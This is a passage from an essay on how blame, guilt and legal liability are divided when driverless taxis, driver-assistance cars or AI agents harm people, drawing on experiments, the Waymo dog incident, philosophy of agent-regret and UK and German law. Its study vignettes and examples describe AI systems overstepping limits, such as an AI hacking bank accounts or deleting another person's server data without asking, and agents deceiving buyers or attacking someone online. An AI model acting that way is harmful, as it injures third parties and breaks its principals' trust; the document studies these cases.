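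Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less aware of the road and less able to take over, but this perceived ability had no significant effect on how responsible they held the driver. They blamed drivers whose minds had wandered about as much as drivers who had chosen to do something else. Even the driver who had paid full attention received only about ten points less blame than the distracted ones. In the study's statistical model, the car's rating was about 65 points below the driver's and the manufacturer's about 56 points below.

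Beckers and colleagues think a person's responsibility should not exceed their ability to control what happens, and conclude that the public blames drivers too much. That conclusion is too hasty for the driver who was reading the news, because people may reasonably blame the driver for that choice. It is more convincing for the driver whose mind wandered, and most convincing for the one who was watching the road but could not react in time.

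Participants in the study rated "responsibility" in a broad sense that included legal and causal responsibility, so some may have meant only that the driver was officially in charge. The published description of the long daydream says it lasted "a few seconds", which may help explain why longer distractions did not lead to significantly more blame.

The experiments support Elish's idea fairly well for supervising drivers. People blame these drivers even when they could do little, and blame the machine less because a driver is present. The idea does not fit the rider, who was just as near to the crash but got less than half as much blame as the car or its maker. Blame seems to depend on having a brake pedal or an override button, even one that the person had no real chance to use.

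### Adding a developer to the story

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described a scenario to people in the UK and the US in which a user tells a widely used AI to "generate money quickly." The AI decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars. In five studies, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far each party caused the loss, was to blame for it and could have foreseen it. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without each party.

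| Story | Participants | Blame for user | Blame for AI | Blame for developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry asks for money | 50 | 45 | 78 | |
| Henry asks for money, which he wants for a political campaign | 56 | 50 | 74 | |
| Henry only tells the AI about his campaign and his need for funds | 52 | 49 | 73 | |
| Henry orders the AI to hack the bank | 54 | 87 | 47 | |
| Henry orders the hack, and the developer had released the AI knowing it could help attack banks | 81 | 88 | 49 | 78 |
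| Henry asks for money and goes shopping, and the developer had not tested the AI properly | 78 | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| Henry asks for money, and the story describes the AI as two components | 80 | 28 | 70 and 79 | |

The first 50 participants blamed the AI more than the user, by an average of 33 points. The effect size was 0.66, meaning the average gap was about two thirds of the standard deviation of individual participants' gaps. When the user, Henry, ordered the hack, participants blamed him more than the AI (effect size 0.96). This fits the view that a seller who orders an AI to lie is far more to blame than one who only asks for the best price.

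Carro and Lagnado report that adding a careless developer lowered the user's ratings but not the AI's. The user's blame fell from 50 to 36 (p = .044), or about 0.4 standard deviations. His causal rating fell from 51 to 38, and his foreseeability rating from 42 to 25. The AI's blame went from 74 to 68, which was not a significant difference. When the user ordered the hack, the developer's carelessness did not reduce his blame.

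The evidence for this effect on the user is weaker than it first appears. The two groups came from separate studies, with average ages of about 38 and 46, and the story with the developer left out the political campaign. The first 50 participants, whose story also lacked the campaign, gave the user 45. The drop from that figure is about 9 points, which could easily be chance in samples of this size. A direct test also found no significant difference between the change in the user's blame and the change in the AI's. Still, the user's blame did not rise, even though in the story with the developer he left the AI unsupervised while he bought groceries, and the developer said that users were expected to watch it.

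Describing the AI as a language model and a tool that carries out the model's plans had a larger effect, lowering the user's blame from 50 to 28 (p < .001) even though he had given the same instruction. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame one more without blaming another less. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people assign less responsibility to each party when a story contains more parts.

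They also argue that their results run counter to the idea of a responsibility gap, because people still hold humans responsible when an AI acts on its own. But a responsibility gap exists when nobody deserves the blame, and it remains even if the public makes somebody a scapegoat. In any case, the developer in the story had neglected its safety tests, so a human organisation was at fault.

### When jurors may not blame the machine

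A juror may have to divide fault into shares that add up to 100%, and the law gives no share to a machine. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens to the machine's share. As mock jurors, 199 American adults with university degrees each judged two of four stories. In one, a fan's fake recordings of an influencer helped a scammer convince her husband that she had been kidnapped. In another, a man with a kidney condition followed an AI's diet plan and a friend's advice to fast. In a third, an editor uploaded an author's unpublished novel to an AI, which later repeated parts of it to strangers.

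The fourth story resembles the deletion of PocketOS's data. A restaurant owner shares a server with a neighbour who runs an electronics shop. He gives an AI the password and asks it to fix his slow website, but doesn't mention that the server also holds the neighbour's files. The AI finds the server full and deletes old data without asking, which costs the neighbour $100,000. The neighbour had set up the server, left the files unlabelled and ignored two emails recommending backups.

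Participants first divided the fault between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one story. One participant gave it 65% for the deleted data because it had not checked with anyone first. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again without it. Three participants who had given identical first answers about the leaked novel redistributed the AI's 15% differently.

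| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant A, second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | |
| Participant B, second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | |
| Participant C, second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | |

Nguyen and colleagues call it *blame leakage* when the AI's share goes to the victim or the user instead of the company. Participant A gave the whole share to the company, so nothing leaked. Participant B scaled up the other three shares in proportion. If the AI's share was *a* and another party's share was *s*, both in per cent, scaling up gives that party

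100*s* / (100 − *a*)

which is about 41% for the user here. Participant C went further and raised the victim and the user above their scaled-up shares, while cutting the company's.

The researchers compared the 97 judgements that gave the AI some fault with a benchmark that moved the AI's whole share to the company. Against this benchmark, 71 judgements (73%) shifted part of the AI's share to the user or the victim. The user alone received it in 31 of these, the victim alone in 23 and both in 17. When the researchers used scaled-up shares as the benchmark instead, 26 of 95 judgements (27%) showed such a shift.

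The higher figure depends on the assumption that the company should take the blame for everything the AI did. There are good arguments for this, since employers usually answer for their employees, but participants who disagreed were not mistaken. The lower figure is better evidence that people shift blame towards users and victims. Most participants had assigned the AI no fault, so this stronger form of blame-shifting occurred in only about 7% of all judgements.

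Finally, the researchers taught participants how shares of fault would determine payments, and showed them the payments as they adjusted the shares. Some learned rules with a sharp threshold, such as one that gives nothing to a victim with any fault. Only 10 of 258 judgements under these rules crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned rules without a threshold. Together, the threshold rules increased findings that favoured the victim by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

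Participants who did cross a threshold rarely mentioned the money. One raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, the point at which it might have to pay everyone's share, and justified this by assuming that the company had assured the user the data would be safe, though the story mentioned no such assurance. This participant may have decided on the outcome first and then found a fault to justify it.

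Mock jurors who answer alone online don't deliberate as a real jury does. When they must divide 100% of the blame, their answers measure how they compare the parties, not how much blame each deserves. If a juror gave 40% to the buyer of the misdescribed car for skipping an inspection, the seller's share would shrink, even though the instruction to the agent would be just as careless.

### What participants have not judged

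The rider in Awad and colleagues' study gained nothing from the pedestrian's death, unlike the rider whose taxi swerved onto the pavement. People might assign more blame to a rider who benefited, even though that rider had no more control. An experiment could test this by telling the same story with and without a truck coming towards the taxi.

Carro and Lagnado swapped the human and the AI, so that an AI told Henry to make money and he chose to hack the bank. Henry's blame rating was then 94 and the AI's was 26. They did not include a story in which one human instructs another, so it is unclear whether a client who gives a vague instruction to software gets more or less blame than one who gives the same instruction to a human broker.

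All these participants also judged invented people from short descriptions that stated the facts plainly. They had not been hurt themselves and were not judging their own conduct. Real observers often have to guess at the facts, as Scott Shambaugh did when an AI agent attacked him online and he had to guess whether its operator had ordered the attack. Rumours like the one about the Harry Potter film may take the place of missing facts. Experiments with people who have used an agent that harmed someone, or who have been harmed by one, could show whether their judgements differ from those of strangers.

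### When assigned blame is evidence of deserved blame

Observers' judgements are better evidence of who deserves blame when they respond to what matters morally and ignore what does not. Some of the results are encouraging by this test. People blamed Henry much more for ordering a crime than for making a vague request, and blamed drivers less for mistakes in difficult situations.

Nguyen and colleagues checked this more systematically by asking participants whether each party should have prevented the harm and whether it could have. Among pairs of parties that had both contributed unintentionally, the one with more of these features received at least as much fault in 84% of cases, compared with 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. But parties with identical features received shares within ten points of each other in only 37% of cases, compared with 27% at random. People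 seem much better at judging which party is more to blame than how much blame each should get.

Other results fail the test. Participants blamed Henry as much for telling an AI about his political ambitions as for asking it to make money, but blamed him much less when the story described the AI as two components. Participants in the study by Beckers and colleagues recognized that a driver was less able to prevent a crash but held the driver just as responsible. A large majority blame the supervising driver, but if they are all making the same mistake, their agreement is no more reliable than one person's judgment. It therefore does not defeat the excuse that attention drifts without any decision.

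Showing people both versions of a story could test whether they stand by such judgements. In most of these experiments, each participant saw only one version and so could not notice an inconsistency. Someone who read about Henry twice, first with a single AI and then with an AI in two parts, would probably find it hard to defend blaming him twenty points less the second time.

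## Guilt, regret and distress in people whose AI did harm

Users also judge themselves, and may feel terrible about a harm nobody should blame them for. On the evening of 30 November 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in San Francisco ran over a small dog while taking a family home from a tree-lighting event. KTVU's *Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco* gives the fullest account. The father wrote on Reddit that his children started crying, his wife screamed, and they cried out that "we" had killed a dog. He tried to stop the car but couldn't work out how. The screen showed "Thank you" or something like it, and he tapped it a few times before giving up and taking his family home. He then called Waymo, the police and the city's helpline, and walked back. He could hear the dog yelping, but he kept his distance because the crowd seemed volatile.

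Waymo confirmed that one of its cars "made contact with a small, unleashed dog in the roadway". Waldron, who reported the story for Mission Local, also found a complaint to the helpline at 8:25 p.m. about a Waymo at that intersection. Almost everything known about what happened inside the car comes from the father's anonymous posts, and he did not reply to Waldron's request for comment. Futurism noted that he described the dog rolling around in the road before the car hit it, but also said he hadn't seen it before the impact. Both could be true if his children told him what they had seen. City officers heard, but never confirmed, that the owners had the dog put down.

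The family had booked a ride home, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they did anything wrong. Still, "we killed a dog" seems a natural thing to shout, which raises the question of whether there is any truth in it.

### Five kinds of bad feeling

Most philosophers understand *guilt* as a painful feeling about having done something wrong, while *shame* is about what sort of person one is. A seller who told a software agent only to get the best price might feel guilty about that instruction, and ashamed of being someone who never wondered what the agent would tell buyers. *Agent-regret* is distress at a harm that one's own action caused without any fault. A spectator can be just as sad about the harm, but their sadness isn't agent-regret because they didn't cause it.

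The philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the term *moral distress* in 1984 for nurses who know the right thing to do but whose institutions prevent them from doing it. The father in the taxi was in a similar position for a few minutes, when he thought they should stop and get help but the car drove on.

*Moral injury* is lasting psychological harm from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's deepest moral beliefs. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay developed the idea in his work with Vietnam veterans and emphasised betrayal by people in authority. A passenger would be unlikely to suffer it after one collision with a dog. It is more plausible in a supervising driver who trusted a manufacturer's claims about a car that then maimed someone.

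These feelings call for different responses. Telling the father that he did nothing wrong might relieve guilt, but it would do little for his frustration at being unable to stop. A more obvious button could have prevented that frustration.

In Undark, Schiavi borrows another term from clinical ethics, "moral residue", for the sense of responsibility that remains after a justified decision when no option met every obligation. A passive occupant made no such decision, so the term fits the engineers better, if they had to decide how a taxi should weigh its rider's safety against a pedestrian's.

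### The lorry driver

Bernard Williams coined "agent-regret" to describe what a lorry driver feels after running over a child through no fault of his own. People feel sorry for the driver and try to comfort him, but they also think there is, in Williams's words, "something special about his relation to this happening". They expect him to feel worse than a passer-by who saw the accident, and to want to do something for the parents. They would have doubts about a driver who got over it "too blandly or readily".

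Zhao argues in *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing* that agent-regret is a kind of guilt. The two feel the same and produce the same wish to compensate the victim, and drivers who kill someone through no fault of their own usually call what they feel guilt. Darin Strauss was eighteen when a classmate on a bicycle swerved in front of his car and died. The police found that he was not at fault, and he did not blame himself, but he felt guilty for decades because, in his words, "I had killed someone." Zhao concludes that guilt requires only a sense that some part of oneself is implicated in something bad, not a belief that one did wrong, and that most people regard everything they do, even by accident, as part of themselves.

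Zhao may be right about how people use the word, but a separate name still helps us work out what someone owes. A person who did wrong should admit it, and the lorry driver has no wrongdoing to admit.

Unlike the lorry driver, the rider whose taxi swerved onto the pavement also feels relief, because the swerve saved them from the truck. Wojtowicz, in *The Purity of Agent-Regret*, argues that people can feel agent-regret without regretting the result. If so, a rider who prefers a stranger's broken leg to their own worse injury could still feel bad that the stranger was hurt for their sake.

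Some people also feel guilty about their relief. Zhao discusses survivors who lived only because somebody else died. Many philosophers think that being glad of an event commits a person to being glad of whatever was necessary for it, so these survivors seem committed to being glad of a death. The rider isn't committed to being glad of the pedestrian's injury, because the escape required only the swerve, and the rider would have been just as safe if the pavement had been empty. The rider can consistently be glad that the taxi swerved and wish that nobody had been standing there.

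### Whether a rider can feel agent-regret

Unlike the lorry driver, the rider was reading, not driving. Zhao distinguishes three ways in which people who feel guilty can be a cause of harm. In the first, the harm results from something the person did, as in the lorry driver's case. In the second, the person is merely the means by which the harm happens. Elvis Presley, whose twin was stillborn, believed he had caused the death by taking more than his share of nutrients in the womb. In the third, the harm happens because of something others do to or for the person. One man's car hit ice and overturned on a bridge, and a firefighter who came to rescue him fell through a gap in the road and died. The man said he "immediately felt guilty".

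The rider is most like the man on the bridge, because the taxi broke the pedestrian's leg while protecting its passenger. It would therefore be unsurprising if riders felt guilty. Zhao deliberately leaves open whether they should, because the theory explains what people regard as part of themselves, not what really is. Zhao also thinks that people feel guilt only if they see their causal role as fairly significant. The manager who sent the lorry out that morning helped to cause the child's death too, but probably would not feel guilty.

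The taxi was on that street only because the rider had booked it, whereas a bus would have made its journey without any particular passenger. The rider is therefore more closely connected to the accident than a bus passenger or a bystander would be, but so is a passenger in an ordinary taxi. If a careful human driver had hit the dog, the family would have been upset and might even have tried to comfort him, but he would have been the one to think "I killed a dog". The family were still passengers rather than drivers, but they may have said "we" because there was nobody else in the driverless car to have that thought.

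So it makes sense for a rider to regret having been the reason the car was there, but there is nothing wrong with a rider who doesn't. People would find it chilling if the lorry driver felt only what a passer-by feels, but they would probably think no worse of a rider who felt only sorrow and concern for the pedestrian.

Daniel Story, the philosopher who rode with Charlie in the Tesla for the Prindle Institute, holds that anyone who chooses to use a self-driving car and harms someone with it should feel first-personal regret about taking it out that day, even if they are blameless. He sees "something unsavory" in refusing to acknowledge their connection to the harm. Charlie agrees, and says he would feel "100% responsible" if he hit someone while not paying attention, and at least mostly responsible if he had been paying attention.

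This is convincing for people like Charlie. A supervising driver who watched the road and braked a moment too late is much like the lorry driver, while one who looked away for six seconds should feel guilt, not just regret. But Story's reason is that these users choose to put other people's lives at risk, and the same could be said of anyone who hails a taxi. If that choice obliges the rider to feel agent-regret, it obliges the taxi passenger to feel it too.

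### The child and the seller

A child sitting beside the rider did not choose the trip. She may be frightened and very sad, but she has no action of her own to regret, even if she begged her parents to go and see the tree. She could still feel guilty, as Elvis did about something that happened before he was born. Young children may not distinguish "we were in the car that hit the dog" from "we killed the dog", so a parent should tell her plainly that she did not do it. If she had thrown a stone at the dog, the parent might model remorse for her, but doing so here would be a mistake.

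The seller who reads the conversation log a week after the sale resembles the lorry driver more than the rider does, because the agent spoke on the seller's behalf and the seller's own instruction influenced what it said. Agent-regret can be fitting for a first-time user who had a good excuse for giving that instruction, but a seller who knew how such agents bargain should feel guilty.

Unlike the lorry driver, who cannot do anything for the child, the seller can still correct the lie, and will have another reason to feel bad if they don't. The seller may also feel very little, because they read about the harm in a line of text rather than witnessing it, so a user's feelings are a poor measure of what they owe.

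### Moral entanglement

Goetze's *Mind the Gap* (2022) extends Williams's idea to machines. Suppose a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents did not do it and may not be to blame. But they should apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. It would be strange if they only scolded the child, as someone at the next table might. Goetze says this is because the parents are *morally entangled* with what the child did. Their past actions have influenced the child so much that nobody can say exactly where their agency ends and the child's begins.

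On this account, an entangled person has reason to take on some of a wrongdoer's duties, such as apologising, explaining and making amends, even though they are not to blame. The reason is stronger when the connection is more central to who the person is, so a parent has more reason to answer for a child than a citizen has to answer for a state. Goetze counts the lorry driver as entangled with his own earlier self, because it is unclear what he might have done differently, even though he had no reason at the time to do it.

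Goetze is mainly concerned with computing professionals, whose choices of training data and goals influence everything a system does later. But he also says that users are entangled with these systems because of how they set them up and deploy them. This fits the operator of MJ Rathbun, who could not say when a line had appeared in the agent's personality document, and so did not know where their own agency ended. The car seller, who wrote one short instruction, is less entangled.

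The rider is hardly involved in the harm, because they only typed in a destination, and the car and the company controlled everything after that.

Goetze's account relies too heavily on identity. A car dealer might pride herself on her AI sales agents, while a man uses one once and thinks no more about it. If each agent tells a buyer the same lie, the account suggests that the dealer has more reason to put things right. She may well have, but surely because she knows more and sells more cars, not because selling cars is part of who she is. The man's indifference shouldn't reduce what his buyer can ask of him, since that buyer lost just as much.

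### Whether the feeling is irrational

An obvious objection is that it makes sense to feel bad about yourself only if you did something bad. In *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, Sussman (2014) notes that people expect the lorry driver to feel something like self-reproach, although he was sober, attentive and driving at a safe speed, but that his friends then tell him it wasn't his fault, as if the feeling were a mistake.

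Zhao replies that "you shouldn't feel guilty" can mean either that the feeling misrepresents the facts or that the person does not deserve to suffer. Grief at a death is not a mistake, even though nobody deserves it. Zhao cites a woman who killed a motorcyclist when a gleam of light briefly blinded her as she drove. She grew impatient when friends told her that it was just an accident. She knew that it was, but, as she said, "I hit him, I took his life".

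There is also a practical defence of the feeling. The philosopher Daniel Jacobson points out that a real driver, unlike one in a thought experiment, cannot assume he is blameless. He may have been going slightly too fast. A decent person would look for grounds to criticise himself, because most people are too quick to excuse themselves. This defence applies well to users of software agents, who can reread their instructions and the warnings they ignored. It applies much less to the rider, who could review the whole evening and find nothing they should have done differently.

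The feeling need not be irrational, but it can be excessive, and carrying it for decades helps nobody. It can also distract people from other causes of the harm. For *The crash of emotions*, Kotašková, Azzamová and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 people in a central European city who had been in crashes or near-crashes as drivers, cyclists, pedestrians or witnesses. Participants mentioned wet roads and bad junctions, but the conversations kept returning to who was guilty. One man, Jason, imagined his steering snapping and his car hitting a bus stop. He said it wouldn't be his fault, but people could blame him "because it's my car". Kotašková and colleagues argue that this focus on individual guilt draws attention away from a transport system that makes crashes normal.

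Their sample is small, and their theory goes well beyond what the interviews can establish. But the worry is reasonable for driverless taxis, because a rider who feels guilty may be less inclined to ask the company whether the car should have seen the dog.

### What other people expect the user to feel

In *Guilt Without Fault* (Aguiar, Hannikainen and Aguilar Barriga, 2022), participants generally agreed that nobody should feel guilty about what they can't control, and denied that the occupants of a self-driving car should feel guilty after an accident. But they still attributed guilt to those occupants. In one study, participants also considered passengers in a self-driving car more legally liable than either the passengers or the driver of an ordinary car, especially when the researchers had prompted them to think about the passengers' feelings of guilt.

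That last result gives users a reason to be careful about saying they feel guilty. If a rider tells a crowd "I feel so guilty", listeners may take this description of a feeling as a confession. *Guilt Without Fault* found in another of its studies that judgements of responsibility were more closely tied to expressions of guilt than to expressions of sadness, remorse or anger.

*完全自动驾驶车辆事故的责任归属* (roughly, "Attributing responsibility for accidents involving fully automated vehicles") describes seven experiments with 2,668 participants. The experiments compared an owner in a driverless car, a rider in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi, none of whom could control the vehicle that injured a pedestrian. Participants in both China and South Korea held the users of driverless vehicles more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger. They did so even when they imagined themselves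 as the user, which suggests that real riders might judge themselves the same way.

Americans may have assigned some blame to Hank as a mere passenger because people are generally reluctant to give anyone a zero. That reluctance can't explain this result, because it would have raised the ordinary taxi passenger's score too. Participants thought the driverless riders could better foresee what might happen, not that they had more control. This is a doubtful reason if the driverless taxi is less likely to hit someone than an ordinary one.

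### Evidence from train drivers and other accidents

There seem to be no studies yet of guilt or trauma in riders whose driverless car hurt someone, or in people whose software agent did, so the available reports are individual accounts. ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) describes Elliot Slade, whose taxi drove through traffic cones on a freeway and sped up while police shouted at it to stop. Nobody was hurt. He later said that getting into a Waymo again was "kind of freaky" and that he had "a bit of PTSD". He was speaking figuratively, and he had feared for his own life. If a rider is badly shaken after a collision, some of that may be fear rather than moral feeling.

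Train drivers are the best-studied people in a comparable position. They often cannot avoid hitting a person on the track, they have to watch it happen, and they are rarely in physical danger. *Health Effects of Person-Under-Train Incidents on Train Drivers* (Lay and Kaifie, 2025) reviewed nine studies with 3,425 participants. Estimates of the rate of post-traumatic stress disorder ranged from 0% to 55.3%.

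| Drivers assessed | Result |
|---|---|
| One month after a railway suicide, by the ICD-10 definition of PTSD | 48% |
| The same drivers, by the stricter DSM-IV definition | 18% |
| Four weeks after an incident, control group in a study of treatment | 38.7% |
| Four weeks after an incident, treatment group in that study | 55.3% |
| Drivers in a retrospective study, any lasting effects of trauma | 8.5% |
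| Drivers above the cut-off for probable PTSD on a questionnaire | 6.6% |

Much of the variation comes from timing and definitions. Rates were high in the first weeks and then fell. Only one of the studies compared lifetime PTSD in drivers who had experienced an incident and drivers who had not. The odds were about twice as high in those who had (odds ratio 2.06, 95% confidence interval 0.94 to 4.55), but the difference could have been due to chance. Time off work also varied widely, from a median of 3 days in one study to an average of 47 among London Underground drivers. In another study, 14% of drivers stayed away for more than six months, and all of them moved to indoor jobs or retired early.

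These figures can't be transferred to riders, mainly because the studies measured trauma and not guilt. Train drivers also differ from riders in that they operate the machine, may face several deaths in a career, and often see someone who meant to die. Drivers took longer off work when the victim was badly hurt than after a minor injury, so a broken leg would probably distress a rider less than a death would.

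People can be traumatized by a death they had no part in. Carnall, Mason and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,912 people who work in the British rail industry for *Psychosocial hazards, posttraumatic stress disorder, complex posttraumatic stress disorder, depression, and anxiety*. Witnessing a fatality and hearing about one were both associated with PTSD or complex PTSD, with odds ratios between 1.77 and 2.10. A survey taken at one time cannot establish causation. But if hearing about a death can be enough to cause trauma, a rider's nightmares are not evidence that the rider did anything.

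There is less evidence on guilt itself. Zhao quotes posts on a website called Accidental Impacts by drivers who had killed someone without being at fault. One wrote, "I feel guilty and wish it would have been me". The posts show that blameless people can feel intense guilt, but not how many do, because drivers who recovered quickly have little reason to write there.

### Expecting to feel less guilty

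Guilt also matters before people act, because expecting to feel it often keeps them from doing wrong. *AI increases unethical consumer behavior* reports four studies in which customers were more inclined to behave unethically when dealing with an AI or a robot instead of a person, because they expected to feel less guilty. Giving the machine humanlike features reduced the effect. These customers were cheating a machine, whereas the car seller's buyer is human. The finding would apply more directly if the buyer had also sent an agent, since the seller might then forget the person behind it.

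Gratch and Fast (2022), in *The power to harm*, review research on people acting through an AI and conclude that they may behave less ethically and be more willing to deceive. Similarly, in earlier work on human intermediaries, people who acted through others believed they were behaving ethically but showed less kindness to those affected and expected less retaliation. These findings agree with the die-roll experiments in which people cheated more after delegating, although those experiments did not establish that guilt was the reason.

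Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, concluded from a laboratory experiment that people can "rid themselves of guilt more easily" by delegating to machines than to other people. However, the experiment was about how people judge a moral outcome when an artificial agent produces it, so "guilt" here is closer to blame from others than to a feeling.

If people expect little guilt when they delegate but feel a lot when something goes wrong, they will take too little care and then suffer for it. Nobody has tested this. Researchers could ask users how they would feel if their agent deceived someone, then compare the answers with those of users who have just found out that their agent had.

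### What a blameless user should do

Goetze (2021), in *Moral entanglement*, distinguishes three things "taking responsibility" can mean: accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling them. A blameless user can assume and fulfil obligations without accepting fault.

If an ordinary taxi hurt someone, the driver would stop, get out, call for help and speak to the injured person. When there is no driver, the rider may be the only person in the car who can do any of this. Like a bystander's, the rider's duties come mainly from being there and able to help, but they are more demanding because nobody else in the car will act. The rider should try to stop the car, call an ambulance and the company, stay if it is safe, and tell the truth about what happened. If the taxi has already driven off, the rider should at least call.

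The father did most of this. He reported the collision to three organisations and went back. One reader commented under Waldron's article that passengers can stop a Waymo by pressing a button and that they would have done so immediately, but that is easier to say than to do when people are screaming. It might have helped the dog's owner if the father had told someone in the crowd who he was, but he had just left frightened children at home and had good reason not to approach angry strangers.

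A rider also needs to take some care in what they say to the victim. "I was in the car, and I'm so sorry you're hurt" is honest and kind, but "I'm sorry I did this to you" is false and could mislead the pedestrian about whom to hold responsible. Offering to be a witness would probably help the pedestrian more than either statement. A rider who wants to visit the pedestrian in hospital should ask first, because the visit may help the rider more than the pedestrian.

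The user of a software agent should first stop it, since it may be making the same false claim to the next buyer. They should then keep the log, tell the person affected what was false, put right what they can and report the failure to the developer. An apology from the agent does not replace one from the user because, as Schiavi observes, an AI can simulate regret but cannot truly repair the damage or ask forgiveness.

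### What companies owe distressed users

A company that removes the driver takes over the driver's job of responding to an accident. At a minimum, passengers should be able to stop the car without searching for a control while their children scream. Waymo offers a "Pull over" option, but the father did not find it when he needed it. He later suggested that the car should check on its passengers if it detects panicked screaming, and said a human driver would have reacted to a bump followed by "a car full of screaming people". His idea seems sensible, though it would involve listening to passengers. A call from staff after any unexplained bump might achieve the same thing.

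A Waymo manager phoned him the next morning, acknowledged the collision and offered support services. According to his posts, the company also sent staff to look for the dog's owner and offer veterinary help. SFist reports that he was satisfied with this response, and he planned to keep using the service. A call that evening would have been better, because the worst of his distress had passed by morning.

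Companies are right to offer support, but they should not assume that any programme will work. In the treatment study that Lay and Kaifie describe, drivers who received the intervention had more PTSD at four weeks than the control group and took a median of 44 days to return to work, compared with 18 for the control group. The groups may have differed from the start, and both improved over the following months. Lay and Kaifie recommend identifying people at high risk early, but note that nobody yet knows whether this prevents PTSD.

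Companies whose agents act online have a simpler task. They can alert the user as soon as someone complains, make it easy to stop the agent and correct what it said, and avoid suggesting that the user is at fault before anyone has checked.

Users may need an explanation more than anything else. The father thought a human driver might not have avoided the dog either, but he had no way to find out. Waymo had the car's data and promised to examine whether anything could have prevented the collision. Waymo should tell him what it finds, even if it finds that a better car would have stopped.

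## Who pays: the law on riders, drivers and users of AI agents

The pedestrian whose leg the taxi broke may need surgery and miss months of work. Someone has to cover those costs, and the law often decides who regardless of who was at fault. *Civil liability* means having to compensate a victim, and an insurer often pays. *Criminal liability* means facing punishment, which nobody can insure against, and a person can face either kind of liability without the other.

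### The rider

In Great Britain, the taxi's insurer would pay. *Liability of insurers etc where accident caused by automated vehicle*, a section of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 that took effect in April 2021, makes an insurer liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The pedestrian wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless, and the rider could claim from the same insurer if the taxi had hurt them. Anyone else legally at fault remains liable too, which would include the truck driver who crossed the centre line.

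The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for licensed operators with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a driverless journey. It also makes it an offence to use a vehicle that has neither a driver nor a licensed operator, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the vehicle kills someone. Passengers might count as using the vehicle, but they have a defence if they did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that nobody was overseeing it. That defence would cover a rider who books through an ordinary app, but not someone who rigs their own car to drive them home from the pub.

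These parts of the 2024 Act were not yet in force in June 2026, and the government aims to implement the Act in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme*. The law firm Simmons & Simmons reports in *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) that permits for driverless passenger services have been available since 15 May 2026. But Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the first service in London instead uses cars with private hire licences, which require a human driver.

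German law reaches the same result for the rider under different rules. A vehicle's *keeper*, usually its owner, is liable for accidents regardless of fault, while a driver is liable only if at fault, according to the law firm Ashurst. A 2017 reform doubled the limit on the keeper's liability for personal injury to €10 million for accidents involving highly automated driving, as CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany* notes. Since 2021, Germany has also allowed vehicles without a driver in defined areas. A human "Technical Supervisor" must be able to intervene in an emergency, according to Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving*. The rider is not the keeper, driver or supervisor, and so owes the pedestrian nothing under these rules.

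The owner of a driverless car would be in a different legal position from a passenger, even if neither was driving. In Kauppinen's example, Jerry's well-maintained car goes out of control. In Germany, Jerry would be liable as its keeper. Kauppinen treats owners and taxi passengers much alike when discussing who should bear the danger in a crash, because both chose the trip. The law has a practical reason to distinguish them when deciding who pays compensation, because an owner can arrange insurance before using the car and a passenger on a short ride can't.

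### The supervising driver

The 2024 Act introduces the *user-in-charge*, a person who sits where they could control an authorised self-driving car but is not controlling it while its self-driving feature is on. A user-in-charge is not criminally liable for how the car drives, but can still commit other offences, such as being drunk in charge of it.

The car may ask the user-in-charge to take over, and the immunity ends once the time allowed runs out. The Act requires the government to set rules that make this period long enough for the person to get ready and take control. The car must also deal safely with a person who fails to respond. If it doesn't, the user keeps their immunity for what results. Beckers and colleagues' participants blamed a driver whose car demanded an immediate takeover, but a car designed like that should not get authorisation under the Act.

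The supervising driver in the running case would get none of this protection. Under the Act, a car drives autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. This driver's car needs someone to monitor it, so it does not qualify, and the driver could face a charge of careless driving like any other driver. The Act separates people who must watch from those who need not, but makes no allowance for people who struggle to keep watching because the machine is so reliable.

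From 7 January 2027, companies may not market a car to British users as "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous" unless the government has listed or authorised it as able to drive itself, Simmons & Simmons report. The rule may at least reduce the number of people who misunderstand which kind of car they have. It will also be harder for drivers who buy a car after that date to say that the advertising misled them, and for manufacturers that break the rule to blame the driver.

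Under a German provision reproduced in Haufe's *§§ 1*, a person who switches on a highly automated system and uses it to control the car counts as the driver, even when they aren't steering. Such drivers may turn their attention from the road, but must stay alert enough to take over when the car signals them to or has recognisably reached its limits, according to Gen Re's *Revision of the Road Traffic Act Almost Paves the Way*. In the running case, the injured cyclist could claim from the car's keeper without proving that the driver looked away. The supervising driver owns the car and is therefore also its keeper, so their compulsory insurance would normally pay.

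American courts have punished drivers who were supervising driver-assistance systems, and have also made a manufacturer pay. In December 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light and killed two people in another car. Prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation. The case concerned only Riad's guilt, so the court did not decide how much of the fault was Tesla's.

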